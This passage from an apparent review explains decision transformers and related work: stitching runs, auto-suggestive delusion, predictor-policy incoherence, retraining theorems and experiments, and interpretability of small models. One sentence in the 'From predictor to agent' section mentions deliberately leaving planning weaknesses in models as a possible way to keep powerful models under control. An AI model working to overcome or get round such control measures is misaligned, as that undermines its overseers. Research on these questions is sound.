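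They tested this on five navigation tasks in which the recorded runs covered at most four maze cells and the test journeys were longer. The average success rate rose from 21 per cent for the ordinary clone to 33 per cent with the extra task. Both used the same recordings, but the researchers tuned the weight of the extra task separately for each environment. A goal-conditioned form of implicit Q-learning, a widely used temporal-difference method, reached 10 per cent. A temporal-difference rule that can stitch runs together in a table of five states evidently doesn't always do it well when used to train a large network.

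### Stitching without temporal differences

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, October 2025) questioned the usual explanation more directly. In most realistic settings, two runs never pass through exactly the same state. A value can then spread from one run to another only if the network treats similar states alike, so even temporal-difference learning depends on generalisation. Perhaps generalisation alone could combine parts of different runs, without temporal-difference learning.

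The experiments compared temporal-difference methods with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn values from what happened over the rest of a run and never from another estimate. In each task, the program picks up boxes on a square grid without walls and puts them down on target squares. Three boxes can be arranged in 560 ways on a 4 × 4 grid, and eight boxes in more than a million ways on a 5 × 5 grid.

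The *exact* form of stitching has a shared middle state, like M. In training, the boxes start in one quarter of a 6 × 6 grid and must be moved to a neighbouring quarter. In the test, they must be moved to the diagonally opposite quarter, which the program can do by making two familiar transfers in a row. With one box, DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, was nearly perfect in training and testing, while the two Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the test than in training. With more boxes, only DQN had any real success, and its success rate fell to 0 per cent at four boxes.

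Some of that collapse has another cause. The program sometimes carried one box diagonally too early, which left the boxes in an arrangement on the grid that it had never seen. Failures from that point may come from the unfamiliar arrangement as much as from an inability to stitch.

In the *generalised* form, the recorded pieces have no middle state in common. With three boxes on a 5 × 5 grid, one box always starts on its target during training, so the program only moves two. In the test, it has to move all three, so the combination of start and goal is new even though each arrangement is familiar. Here, the Monte Carlo methods did stitch. The difference between training and test success was small for every method except the Monte Carlo version of DQN, which probably explored too little, and it was almost zero for the temporal-difference version of DQN. One Monte Carlo method, contrastive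 reinforcement learning, still did well when trained to move three boxes and tested on four.

Network size had a larger effect than the update rule. Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced value networks of two 256-unit layers with networks of two four-layer blocks, with 1,024 units in each layer. The larger networks narrowed the gap between training and testing for both families, and the improvement exceeded the difference between the families. The researchers tested this only on the generalised task, so it doesn't show that larger networks would make Monte Carlo methods succeed on the exact one. Networks with a more specialised bias, which required that the distance from one state to another never exceed the distance via a third, learned more slowly and scored lower.

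These systems all learned value functions, chose actions by estimated value, and gathered 500 million steps of their own data, so none of them was a decision transformer. Such a system will usually take a rare action if it estimates a high value for it, while a decision transformer still starts from how often the recorded actors took that action. The result shows that a network can connect separate experiences without temporal-difference updates. The failures that Ghugare and colleagues found with more data and more layers are more direct evidence about decision transformers.

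### Variants built to stitch

Several later designs use part of reinforcement learning to help the model combine runs. The Q-learning decision transformer replaces the recorded returns-to-go with labels based on Q-learning, then trains as usual. In the maze with two entrances, the walk from A to M could then carry the label 1, which gives the model an example to follow at A. The Elastic decision transformer varies the length of its context, as *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* describes. Once the model reaches M, it can drop the start at A from its context and use the runs from B. The Elastic decision transformer also uses expectile regression, a method from implicit Q-learning that estimates the upper end of a range of outcomes.

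Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QHyer*, go further and remove the return-to-go. They object that it labels a state by whether the run succeeded, so the same square can carry a 1 in one run and a 0 in another. In one ant maze, they found that returns-to-go gave a useful signal for only 25 per cent of the recorded states and actions. Their replacement, an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal from each state and action, did so for 92 per cent. They train the estimate by a Monte Carlo method and then favour its highest values. They also collected published scores on the standard mazes:

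| Method | Point maze, small | Point maze, medium | Ant maze, medium | Ant maze, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 31.0 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning decision transformer | 57.3 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Elastic decision transformer | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Decision Mamba | 83.4 | 98.7 | 79.6 | 23.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 74.0 | 84.0 | 71.2 | 39.6 |
| QHyer | 118.5 | 173.0 | 92.2 | 44.2 |

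The Q-learning labels helped, but the model remained well behind implicit Q-learning, and the elastic context made no difference in these ant mazes. Decision Mamba's large gain is surprising because the model is a decision transformer with its attention layers replaced by a recurrent design that compresses the past into a running summary. The scores come from different papers with different settings, and most test pairs in these mazes already appear in the training data, so the gain is only tentative evidence that architecture matters a great deal here.

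Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, keep the transformer and its history but drop action prediction. Their network outputs a value for each action, learns from temporal-difference targets and takes the action with the highest value. With that objective, good data coverage and accurate learning are enough for stitching. Like other methods that learn values from fixed data, it is prone to overrating actions that the data don't support, and Lin and colleagues ran separate tests to measure how much it does so.

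## Models that misjudge their own knowledge and their own later moves

After training, a decision transformer's context contains both what the environment produced and the model's own earlier moves. In training, every move in the context came from a recorded actor, so it was evidence of what that actor knew and how well they played. The model's own moves carry no such evidence, but they are encoded the same way, so the network responds to them as it would to recorded moves.

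Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shaking the foundations* that a model that acts should treat its own actions as *interventions*, a term from the study of cause and effect for changes imposed from outside. For example, a high thermometer reading is evidence that the room is warm, but not if someone is holding a match under the thermometer.

### Acting without the expert's information

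*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of a stock trader who has private information. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. The recordings show the trades and the profits but not the private information.

If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on these recordings buys half the time and sells half the time. Once it has bought, it predicts a profit with certainty, because every recorded purchase led to one. In reality, it makes a profit only half the time. With do() marking an intervention, the two probabilities are

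P(rise | buy) = 1, but P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = 1/2

In this error, called *auto-suggestive delusion*, the model treats its own action as evidence of a hidden fact that only the original actor knew. More recordings of the trader wouldn't help, because the model already predicts them as well as anyone could without the private information.

The delusion can do little harm in a single trade, because no later decision depends on it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer case with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The recorded expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

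Suppose a model that imitates this expert happens to start with machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide machine 3's odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by 3. But the expert was six times as likely to choose a machine if it was the best, so a model that treats its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by 6. The odds therefore double, and the model's probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, when it should fall to 8 per cent.

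Repeatedly playing one machine therefore makes the model more likely to keep playing it, whatever the machine pays. In two of three published simulations of 20 plays each, the model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. A model that treated them as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three. Three simulations are weak evidence on their own, but the results match the arithmetic.

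The target return can mislead a model in the same way, because asking for a high return doesn't make the hidden circumstances favourable.

The problem disappears when the model's input contains everything the recorded actor knew. This is nearly true for the simulated walking robots, because the model receives their full state, so we can learn little about the problem from good results on them.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden facts. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and training raises the probability of the expert's answer. The model's own move stays in the context, so the network learns what to do after moves that reveal nothing about the hidden facts. Recorded runs can't replace the expert, even if they include every possible sequence of moves. Once the model departs from a recorded run, the rest of that run no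 longer shows what would have followed, and another run that begins with the model's move may come from a different hidden situation.

### Choosing a move as if someone else will finish the game

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about the future that can occur even when nothing is hidden. In their example, a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and one that starts with a diamond but includes a heart always loses.

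Suppose the recorded players chose every card at random. Those who started with a diamond won a quarter of their games, because they had to pick two more diamonds by luck. Those who started with a heart won half. By the reweighting formula, a model asked to win gives the diamond a weight of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and the heart 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So it starts with the diamond, the better card, only a third of the time.

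Yet if the model does start with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every recorded player who won after starting that way did the same. Its chance of winning after a diamond is therefore 1, while a random player's is 1/4. The model still chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest. This mismatch is called *predictor-policy incoherence*.

The effect grows quickly with the length of the plan. If the game required ten diamonds in a row, a random player who started with a diamond would win one game in 512, and the model would start with a diamond in only one game in 257. When it did, it would play the other nine cards perfectly. Such a model is too cautious because it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row, even though it could carry them out.

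### Retraining on the games it wins

Now suppose that someone lets the model play many games while asking it to win, keeps the winning games and trains the model to predict the moves in them. Every game that started with a diamond is a win, but only half of those that started with a heart are. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Average reward | Incoherence of the first move |
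|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.057 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.059 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.057 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.044 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.028 |

Only the 1/3 comes from Douglas and colleagues; the later rows apply their rule repeatedly. The last column uses their definition of the incoherence κ of a policy π:

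κ(π) = Σ D_KL( G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s) ), summed over states s

G(π) is the policy that results from keeping only the games that π wins, so G(π)(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s among those games. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions p and q are. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over the actions and is zero when the distributions are the same. A policy's incoherence therefore measures how much its behaviour would change if it copied only the games it wins.

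The table gives the first card's contribution. For the random players, the later cards add about 1.4, excluding positions that nobody can win. The later cards add nothing in the other rows, because the model already plays those cards perfectly.

Under this definition, incoherence includes more than misjudging later moves, as the last column shows. A model trained on the games in the second row would correctly predict that starting with a diamond always wins, but it would still start with a heart half the time, so its incoherence isn't zero.

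The original error has two sources. If the first model had predicted its later play correctly, it would have given the diamond a weight of 1/2 × 1 and the heart 1/2 × 1/2, and started with a diamond 2/3 of the time. Misjudging its later moves lowers that probability to 1/3. The remaining gap, from 2/3 to 1, is there because conditioning on a win doesn't maximise the chance of winning. Retraining closes both gaps. In this game, one round corrects the misjudgement, and later rounds only strengthen the preference for the better card.

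### When retraining leads to the best policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating G leads to an optimal policy, and that the incoherence shrinks towards zero. Their theorem requires:

- a fixed, finite number of steps, with finitely many states and actions and a single starting state
- a reward of 0 or 1 that depends only on the final state and action
- an initial policy that gives every action some probability in every state

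It also assumes that each round of retraining is exact, as it would be with unlimited games and a network that fits them perfectly.

The condition on the initial policy is necessary. If the recorded players always started with a heart, the model and every retrained version of it would too. The first move would then have zero incoherence even though the policy would win only half its games, so low incoherence does not guarantee good play.

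The rule behind the theorem is older. For a reward of 0 or 1, each round computes

new π(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the policy's chance of winning after action a and V(s) is its chance of winning from state s. This is *reward-weighted regression*. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that it never lowers the average return from any state and that it approaches the best possible return, even when actions have random effects.

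They trace the improvement to how much the values of the available actions differ. For a single decision, the gain in average reward is the variance of Q divided by its mean. In the second row of the table, the first card is worth 1 with probability 1/3, and 1/2 with probability 2/3. The variance is 1/18 and the mean is 2/3, so the gain is 1/12, which raises the average reward from 2/3 to 3/4. Retraining would also gradually correct the choice in the small gamble from the earlier section on luck, because the safe action earns the target twice as often.

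Actions that are equally good in the end don't always keep the proportions they had in the original data, contrary to one detail of Douglas and colleagues' proof. Suppose that every game starting with a heart wins, and that a game starting with a diamond wins if the player finishes it well. The random players chose the two cards equally often but won only a quarter of their games after a diamond, so the first model prefers the heart by 4 to 1. From then on, both cards always win and the ratio never changes. The policy is optimal, as the theorem guarantees, but its preference for the heart permanently reflects how badly the original players finished their games.

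### When retraining gets stuck

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict the theorem by showing that a very similar cycle of acting and retraining may never reach the best policy.

We can picture their example as two buttons and two lamps. Pressing the left button lights the left lamp 60 per cent of the time and the right lamp otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. The user asks for each lamp equally often. The best policy is to always press the button on the requested side, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

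Upside-down reinforcement learning pools all the runs and labels each one with the lamp that came on, regardless of which lamp the user asked for. Both buttons are equally common in the pool, so 60 per cent of the runs that lit the left lamp used the left button. The retrained model therefore presses the left button 60 per cent of the time when asked for the left lamp. The next pool has the same proportions, so the policy stays the same in every later round. Even a model that starts with the best policy switches to this one after one round, and its success rate drops from 60 to 52 per cent.

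If the user always asked for the left lamp, each round would multiply the odds of pressing the left button by 1.5. The probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77, and approach 1. The failure therefore requires both chance and a pool of runs made for different goals. When a run aimed at the right lamp lights the left one by accident, it becomes a training example for lighting the left lamp.

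Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, reconcile the two results. If the model learns only from runs that achieved what the user asked for, the algorithm becomes reward-weighted regression and always converges, though it learns more slowly because it discards many runs. The theorem of Douglas and colleagues covers this case, since the only request is to win, but not a decision transformer retrained on pooled runs with many different target returns. For that kind of training, Štrupl and colleagues prove that behaviour is nearly optimal under certain conditions, including an environment close enough to deterministic.

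### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining as a remedy for auto-suggestive delusion, using a simulated padlock of 15 switches. A player flips one switch at a time, and the lock opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten bits of the code were the same in every game and five varied. The recorded experts knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the ten fixed bits but could only guess the rest.

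In the recordings, an expert who had flipped the last switches was about to succeed, so the model also predicted success after its own guesses. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted probabilities of the lock opening and the true ones. The result was 1.3863, the natural logarithm of 4, which is the value for a model that assigns probability 1 to success when the true chance is one in four.

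They then trained the model further on games it had played itself, with its failures labelled as failures. The delusion measure fell to 0.1773, but the share of games in which the lock opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes in 10,240 games. If that was the number played, the increase is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

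The model thus learned that it didn't know the code, but it didn't learn to play much better. The five hidden switches have 32 possible settings, and a player who flips each switch at most once, as the experts did, tries no more than six of them. That limits success to about 19 per cent. Doing better requires flipping some switches back and trying other combinations. Douglas and colleagues expected retraining to encourage this, but the success rate is little evidence that it did.

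The expert recordings were still useful. A model trained on random play for the same total number of updates opened the lock in only 0.05 per cent of games. The original training taught the model how the padlock works, and the retraining corrected what it had wrongly inferred from the experts.

This correction depends on the environment providing the true outcomes of the model's actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output simply goes back into its training data, retraining on it only confirms the delusions. In the stock example, retraining works because half of the model's purchases are now labeled "loss".

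### The tic-tac-toe experiment

For predictor-policy incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, recorded 10,000 games and trained it on them, then repeated the process. They ran the whole experiment four times. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

| Model | First, asked to win | First, no request | Second, asked to win | Second, no request | Incoherence moving first |
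|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 4.63 |

"First" and "second" refer to who makes the opening move. Retraining improved the model's play when it moved first, though most of the gain came in the first round. A perfect player would almost always beat a random opponent, so the model was still far from optimal.

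At the start, a model with no requested result continues games the way typical players in the data would. After one round, it scored 0.73 without a request, close to the 0.71 of the model that had played its new training games. It had begun to imitate its own attempts to win. Over the two rounds, the benefit of asking for a win shrank from 0.14 to 0.07 points, as one would expect if winning was becoming the model's default behaviour.

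This default didn't carry over to moving second, where the score without a request stayed at about a third. The model had moved first in all the retraining games, so it had learned better habits for moving first and not a general tendency to win. Its score for moving second did rise when it was asked to win, which suggests that some of what it learned about good moves applied more widely.

The measured incoherence fell and then rose above its starting value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit and assumes exact retraining. But the experiment gives much stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it reduces incoherence. The card game also shows that the measure is hard to interpret, because incoherence rises whenever copying its own wins would change the model a lot, even for the better.

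### From predictor to agent

The tic-tac-toe experiment kept the architecture and the prediction loss the same throughout, but changed whose games the model was predicting. At first, the model trained on the games of many other players, so its predictions about later moves were correct for them and wrong for itself. Once it trained on its own games, it was increasingly predicting its own play. It then chose early moves according to what it would really do later, which is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

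Retraining also makes it harder to tell a selective imitator from a reward-seeking agent. Each round only imitates successful runs, but under the theorem's conditions, enough rounds produce a policy that wins as often as possible without being asked to. Whether a decision transformer behaves like an imitator or an agent can therefore depend on how many times it has learned from its own results, which is not evident from its architecture.

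The pressure towards reward comes from outside the network, as in the upside-down system of Srivastava and colleagues, because someone has to ask for wins and feed the results back. The theorem also covers only the game used for retraining, so if the maze's exit moved, a retrained model might still run to the old one. The tic-tac-toe scores for moving second are a small example of this limit.

These results suggest that a model trained only on recordings should be worse at long plans than its individual moves would indicate, and that training it on its own results should remove this weakness. Douglas and colleagues mention deliberately leaving such weaknesses in place as a possible way to keep powerful models under control, whereas another proposal, discussed later, is to use online training to make agents safer.

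### Similar behaviour in language models

A language model also continues text that it has partly written itself. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then continues as if an informed writer had made that guess, and defends it. They suggest that training a model on its own outputs, which developers do to turn language models into assistants, helps partly by reducing such errors.

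Behaviour resembling these faults appeared in some later experiments, though they weren't designed to test the theory. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a ten-armed version of the slot-machine problem. They filled the context with random choices and repeated one of them many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when that action's reward was low. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more.

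The small model's behaviour resembles that of the deluded slot-machine player, but it may be plain copying, which a better predictor avoids. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action only 14 per cent of the time, and a delusion that affects even an ideal predictor shouldn't disappear as models grow.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found an effect that fits the theory better. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as words were presented. To separate the effect of errors from that of a long context, they rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Models were less accurate at the hundredth turn when the context contained more mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model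 trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled record with more errors. A predictor of many agents would do the same, since the mistakes are evidence of a careless author.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model remains reliable on a simpler task, adding 1 to a written counter at each step, in settings where it fails to keep the running total. The difficulty of each step therefore seems to matter as well.

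Models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect in Sinha and colleagues' tests. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, so we would expect this result if Douglas and colleagues are right. But these models can also recalculate before each answer, which would make earlier mistakes matter less however the models were trained. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

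## What small trained models compute inside

A model's behaviour often fits several explanations. Researchers can narrow them down by tracing which parts of the network affect a decision and then altering those parts. This is easiest in very small models, and most of the evidence about the internals of decision transformers comes from them.

### A one-layer model among moving obstacles

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese studied a decision transformer that moves around a small grid. It can turn left, turn right or step forward, and the goal is to reach a green square. Obstacles move at random on every step. Walking into an obstacle or a wall ends the run with a reward of −1. Reaching the green square earns up to 1, with the reward shrinking as time passes, and surviving until time runs out earns 0.

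The training data came from runs of varying quality, saved while an agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The decision transformers trained on these runs had up to two layers and up to nine steps of context. The one that performed well most reliably had a single layer with two attention heads and a context of only the current step.

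They also removed two standard components, layer normalisation and the squashing functions on the inputs. Without them, the model's score for each action is the sum of contributions from its parts, so one can measure how much each part adds to the score for stepping forward.

On some tasks, the 2021 models of Chen and colleagues achieved almost exactly the returns they were given as targets. For Bloom's model, the curve of achieved against target return was S-shaped. Achieved return matched the target at −1, at 0 and near 1, but a target of 0.3 produced about 0.8. Bloom attributes this to the data, which contained far more runs with returns near 0.8 than near 0.3.

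The reward depends on when the player reaches the green square, and the model's input includes the time step. No recorded run that arrived early earned 0.3, so an ideal predictor given that target would never step onto the square too soon. The S-shape therefore comes from the network and its limited data, not from the objective. Bloom suggests that arriving at the wrong moment adds little to the training loss compared with confusing success and failure, so the model may use little of its capacity for timing.

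At the three targets that worked, the model behaved as follows (0.90 stands in for 1, which the time penalty puts out of reach):

| Behaviour | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks into walls | No | No | No |
| Walks into obstacles | Yes | No | No |
| Enters the green square | No | No | Yes |

With a target of −1, the model stays off the green square, so it doesn't simply maximise reward. It also avoids walls at every target, even though walking into the nearest one could earn −1, which suggests it isn't aiming for exactly the requested score either. Imitation would explain the wall avoidance if most of the recorded failures were collisions with obstacles rather than walls.

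### Removing parts of the model

The target and the current view enter the network as separate tokens, and the network predicts the action at the position of the view. Only the attention heads can move information from one position to the other, so any behaviour that depends on the target has to involve at least one of them. Bloom tested each part by *ablation*, which here means replacing its output with its average output:

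- Without head 0, the model with a target of −1 entered the green square if it came from above.
- Without head 1, the model with a target of 0.90 walked into obstacles.
- Without the feedforward layer that follows the heads, the model with a target of −1 approached the green square if it came from the left.

So the model avoids the goal in two different ways, depending on where it approaches from. If it had a single representation of the green square as the location of the reward, an ablation would probably affect both approaches alike. Bloom describes the model as having learned combinations of a target and a feature of the view that together trigger an action, which is roughly what one would expect inside a selective imitator.

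The analysis goes furthest for obstacle avoidance at positive targets:

1. The view itself usually adds to the score for stepping forward, unless a wall is directly ahead.
2. The target token carries a further push forward, which grows with the target.
3. If the square ahead is empty, head 1 can attend to the target token and pass that push on.
4. If something is ahead, head 1 attends to the view instead. The push from the target is lost, and the head lowers the score for stepping forward when the object ahead has a high code number.
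5. The feedforward layer amplifies the reduction, and the model turns.

In this account, the consequences of collisions had already shaped the recorded behaviour, and the network learned to reproduce that behaviour without estimating how bad a collision would be.

### An inductive bias nobody intended

Objects have code numbers because of how the game describes a square. It gives one number for the kind of object and another for its colour, and Bloom fed these numbers straight into the network. For the square directly ahead, the trained network multiplied the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742. The sum is that square's direct contribution to stepping forward rather than turning right:

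| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 − 3.71 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 − 1.48 = 0.14 |
| Green square | 8 | 1 | 2.16 − 0.74 = 1.42 |

The object number for an obstacle is three quarters of the number for a goal. The direct contribution strongly discourages walking into a wall but slightly encourages walking into an obstacle, so head 1 has to discourage the latter. This fits the ablation result, in which removing head 1 caused collisions with obstacles. The resemblance also led early versions of the model, which had learned to avoid obstacles, to avoid the green goal square until Bloom trained them more often on the final steps of runs.

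The encoding allowed a better solution. With the colour weight unchanged, any object weight between about 0.09 and 0.25 would have given obstacles a negative contribution and the green square a positive one. The trained weight was 0.27, just outside that range. The encoding was therefore a soft bias in Wilson's sense. With a separate on-off input for each kind of object, the network could have set the weights for obstacles and goals independently.

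Bloom later repeated the work with a better encoding and found mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. The encoding therefore seems to have affected how the trained model produced its behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

Bloom writes of the analysis, "I don't consider any of this rigorous evidence", and presents it as a proof of concept on a tiny model, with settings chosen to make the network interpretable. The green square also had the same colour and sat in the same corner in every run, so the network could have learned to head for the corner. The runs therefore didn't test the case where the three descriptions differ most, which is when the goal moves.

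### A model that has to remember

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023) introduced a larger model, MemoryDT, with three layers and nine steps of context. In its task, the player starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and finds a key and a ball at the end, one on each side. Only the object that matches the first one brings a reward. The first object is out of sight by then, so the model has to rely on its context.

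The recordings came from an agent that had learned the task. In a third of the 24,000 runs, it chose its actions normally. In the rest, a sampling setting made its choices much more random, so the data contain both careful and careless play.

MemoryDT walked to the matching object when given a target of 0.90 and to the other object when given a target of 0. Bloom also steered the agent off its usual route by hand to see what the model would do there. Its preferences were much more spread out there with a target of 0, as if it had begun to imitate the careless player. A model that predicts many agents should do this after a strange move. But a target of 0 also suggests the careless player, so a cleaner test would force the same detours at a high target.

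In one of the four possible layouts, with a target of about 0.90, the model turned around at the end of the corridor until the first object came back into view, and then went to the correct side. This looks like deliberate information-gathering, but with a target of 0 in the same layout, the model turned towards the wrong object 88 per cent of the time, which suggests the network already had the information. Bloom had no explanation for the habit of turning around, which may simply copy detours in the recordings.

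A second post, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), examined how the model represents the first object. The network learns a 256-dimensional vector for each kind of object in each position and adds up the vectors for everything in view. The input doesn't mark which object to remember, but the vectors for keys and balls in the positions where the first object can appear still varied mainly along one direction, with keys at one end and balls at the other.

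If the model relies on this direction, adding two decoy balls to the first view should cancel out a key, even though the key is still there. Bloom and a collaborator tested this with views that never occurred in the training data. They measured the effect on the final choice between left and right. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the same change as swapping the first object. Two decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90. Changing the value along the direction inside the network had much the same effect, and the decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same data.

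This is stronger evidence than the earlier circuit provided, because the analysis predicted a failure before anyone had observed it. The explanation is still incomplete. Single decoys varied in their effects, with one scoring 0.43 and another 0.03 in the same situation. In one layout, reversing the value did not reverse the model's choice at a high target, so the model had learned the matching rule only approximately.

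The finding doesn't favour any of the three descriptions, since an imitator, an agent and a predictor would all need to remember the first object. Knowing how the network combines that memory with the target return would help distinguish them, but the second post leaves this for later work.

### Learning a new task from the context

A decision transformer plays the game it was trained on. A transformer doing *in-context reinforcement learning* instead learns how to act in an unfamiliar task from a record of that task in its context, while its weights stay fixed.

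*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple way to train such a model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Each training example contains a record D of states, actions and rewards from one task, a current state s, and the best action in that state, which the network learns to predict. There is no target return. The actions in the record can be random because the network is not trained to copy them.

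An ideal predictor trained in this way gives each action the probability

P(a | s, D) = Σ P(task | D) × P(a is the best action in s | task), summed over tasks

Choosing actions with these probabilities is equivalent to picking a task at random, in proportion to how probable each task is given the evidence, and then acting as if that pick were right. This is *posterior sampling*, an established method of exploration, known as Thompson sampling when the task is a set of slot machines. In the earlier example with five machines, one loss on machine 3 lowers its probability of being the best to 8 per cent. The ideal predictor would then play machine 3 with a probability of 8 per cent and each of the others with 23 per cent, so its uncertainty leads it to explore even though nobody trained it to.

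The deluded slot-machine player in the last section treated its own choices as evidence. Lee and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each action in the training data depends only on what the recorded player had observed. Such actions carry no hidden information, so the network has nothing to learn from them except their results. Data with extra expert moves breaks this assumption, and models trained on it behaved differently.

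In tests with slot machines, the model matched Thompson sampling. It was also tested in a dark room of 100 squares with an invisible goal, using goals that were not in its training. There it received records of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1, and then averaged 61.5 itself. Training requires someone to supply the best actions, though actions from another trained agent worked nearly as well.

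A model can match Thompson sampling's performance without carrying it out, however. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested two properties that any posterior sampler must have. The first is that only certain totals from the record of past plays matter. With slot machines, these are how often the player has tried each machine and how much it has paid. Sorting the record by reward doesn't change these totals, but it systematically changed the model's choices in every test. A network redesigned to ignore order still failed when the researchers replaced the individual rewards with others that had the same totals.

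The second property is that when the model extends a record with its own predictions, its choices afterward should, on average, match its choices before. Two variants of the model that could also predict rewards failed nearly all tests of this property, though one of them earned about as much as Thompson sampling on one kind of slot machine. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect even slight deviations, so the results are stronger evidence against exact posterior sampling than for a large departure from it.

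### Stored values, planning or something else

Reinforcement learning methods traditionally fall into two groups. *Model-free* methods, such as temporal-difference learning, store an estimate of how good each state or action is and use it to choose what to do. *Model-based* methods use knowledge of where each action leads to plan a route to the goal. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) asked which type of method a Decision-Pretrained Transformer uses.

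One study trained three-layer networks on two kinds of task. One was an open grid of 25 squares with a reward in an unknown place. The other was a maze of up to 127 junctions, where each path repeatedly splits in two and the reward is at one of the dead ends. Every task labelled its locations with new random numbers, so the network had to work out the layout from a record of wandering. In the grid, it performed almost perfectly when the record contained the reward just once. In over 60 per cent of the simulations, it took a shortcut that was not in the record, which copying recorded routes can't explain. Random choices produced such a shortcut in 2 per cent.

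Fang and Rajan trained linear readouts to recover quantities such as position from the networks' internal activity. They also measured how strongly each step in memory influenced a decision, and blocked the networks' access to particular steps during a decision.

The readouts showed little sign of stored values. In the branching maze, they could recover a location's value only within two or three steps of the reward, though a journey can take twelve. In the grid, they could recover value everywhere, but more accurately when it was defined as the straight-line distance to the goal than as the number of moves. The network seemed to encode geometry, from which value can be derived.

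The network also did not appear to trace a route when it made a decision. Tracing a route would require the remembered steps between the player and the goal, but only steps near the player or the goal had much influence, and blocking the ones in between did no harm. Fang and Rajan conclude that the computation fits neither label, and they propose a different strategy for each task.

In the grid, the network first computes the relative positions of the remembered squares. It then computes the angle from the player to the goal and moves in that direction. The readouts could recover both position and angle by the second layer, and blocking steps near the player or the goal at that layer made the decisions worse. The strategy works because every training grid was open. A wall between the player and the goal would presumably make it fail.

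In the branching maze, the best move is back towards the entrance at all but six junctions, which lie on the path from the entrance to the reward. The network appears to mark the remembered steps on this path, starting near the reward and linking outwards. If a marked step involves the current junction, the network takes the direction stored in that step. Otherwise it goes back. In the last layer, the network needed only the steps that involved the current junction, and its choices got worse when it could use only unmarked steps.

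"Neither" may be too strong for the maze. Linking steps backwards from the reward is a way of finding a route, and it resembles how temporal-difference learning spreads value backwards. But the network does this while processing the record, before it receives the player's current location, so testing for planning only at the moment of decision would miss it.

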